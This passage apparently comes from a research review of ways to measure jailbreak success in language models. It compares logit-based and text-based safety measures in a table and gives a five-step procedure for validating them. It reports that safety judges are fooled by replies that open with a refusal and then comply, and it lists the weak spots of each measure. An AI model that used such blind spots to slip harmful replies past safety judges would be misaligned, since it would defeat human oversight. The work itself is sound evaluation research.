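Gao cites *Know Thy Judge* (2025), which tested four open safety judges on replies in different styles, as evidence that style can mislead such judges. In Gao's own test, adding a refusal sentence before an unchanged harmful reply reversed 39% to 88% of the general models' correct verdicts but under 1% of the HarmBench classifier's. A first-token margin would make the same mistake on a reply that apologises and then complies. If researchers use a judge with this weakness to validate a margin, the two will agree on some replies that both get wrong.

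### The measures compared

| Measure | What it observes | Access needed | Cost per prompt | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target log-likelihood | Probability of one fixed opening | Log-probabilities of chosen tokens | One pass over prompt and target | Can rise while refusal stays more likely |
| First-token margin | Two token lists before the reply | Logits of listed tokens | One pass over the prompt | Misses everything after the opening |
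| TLO | Two token lists throughout the reply | Logits of listed tokens at every step | A generated reply | Near guessing for some models and attacks |
| SelfGrader | The user's query | Logits of a grading model | Two passes over grading prompts | Gives the same grade whether the model refuses or answers |
| Internal probe | The model's internal state | Model weights and labelled prompts | Part of one pass | Can rank wordings of one request badly |
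| Refusal keywords | Listed phrases in the reply | Text | A generated reply | Counts empty or off-topic replies as successes |
| HarmBench's classifier | Harmful behaviour and reply | Text | A reply and a pass of a 13-billion-parameter model | Flags some harmless replies |
| StrongREJECT | Refusal, convincingness and specificity | Text | A reply and a run of the grading model | Can score convincing but false answers highly |
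| Human raters | Request and reply | Text | A reply and a person's time | Disagree about partial answers |

### How to validate a logit score

These results suggest a procedure for checking whether a logit score predicts refusal or harmfulness:

1. Before looking at any test results, fix the token sets, the rule for combining them, the position of the reading and the cut-off. In the TLO tests, changing the lists was enough to change the sign of the average margin. Someone who chose the lists afterwards could make the score look much better than it is.

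2. Test the score on prompts, jailbreak methods and models that played no part in those choices. The TLO team also tried learning word lists from the replies themselves. These lists had an AUROC of about 0.93 on the kind of attack or model they came from, but only about 0.65 on others. Results should also appear separately for each model and method, because pooled figures can hide cases in which the score is no better than guessing.

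3. Have at least two people label full replies without seeing the score or the name of the jailbreak method. They should label refusal if the score is meant to predict refusal, and harmfulness if it is meant to predict harm. The sample needs replies from both sides of the cut-off. Ambiguous replies should have their own category, and the results should show what happens when they count as successes and when they count as failures.

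4. Report the false-positive rate and the false-negative rate, with the counts behind them. Overall accuracy can hide both when harmful replies are rare. Small samples also leave a lot of uncertainty. If the score misses 5 of 50 harmful replies, the false-negative rate is 10%, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 21%. Refusal keywords should go through the same test as a baseline.

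5. When there are too many replies for people to read, use a judge that played no part in the search or in setting the cut-off, as Wu and colleagues did in ECHO. Measure its error rates on the human-labelled replies first, including some that open with an apology and then comply. A second judge from a different model family can then show whether the conclusion depends on the choice of judge.
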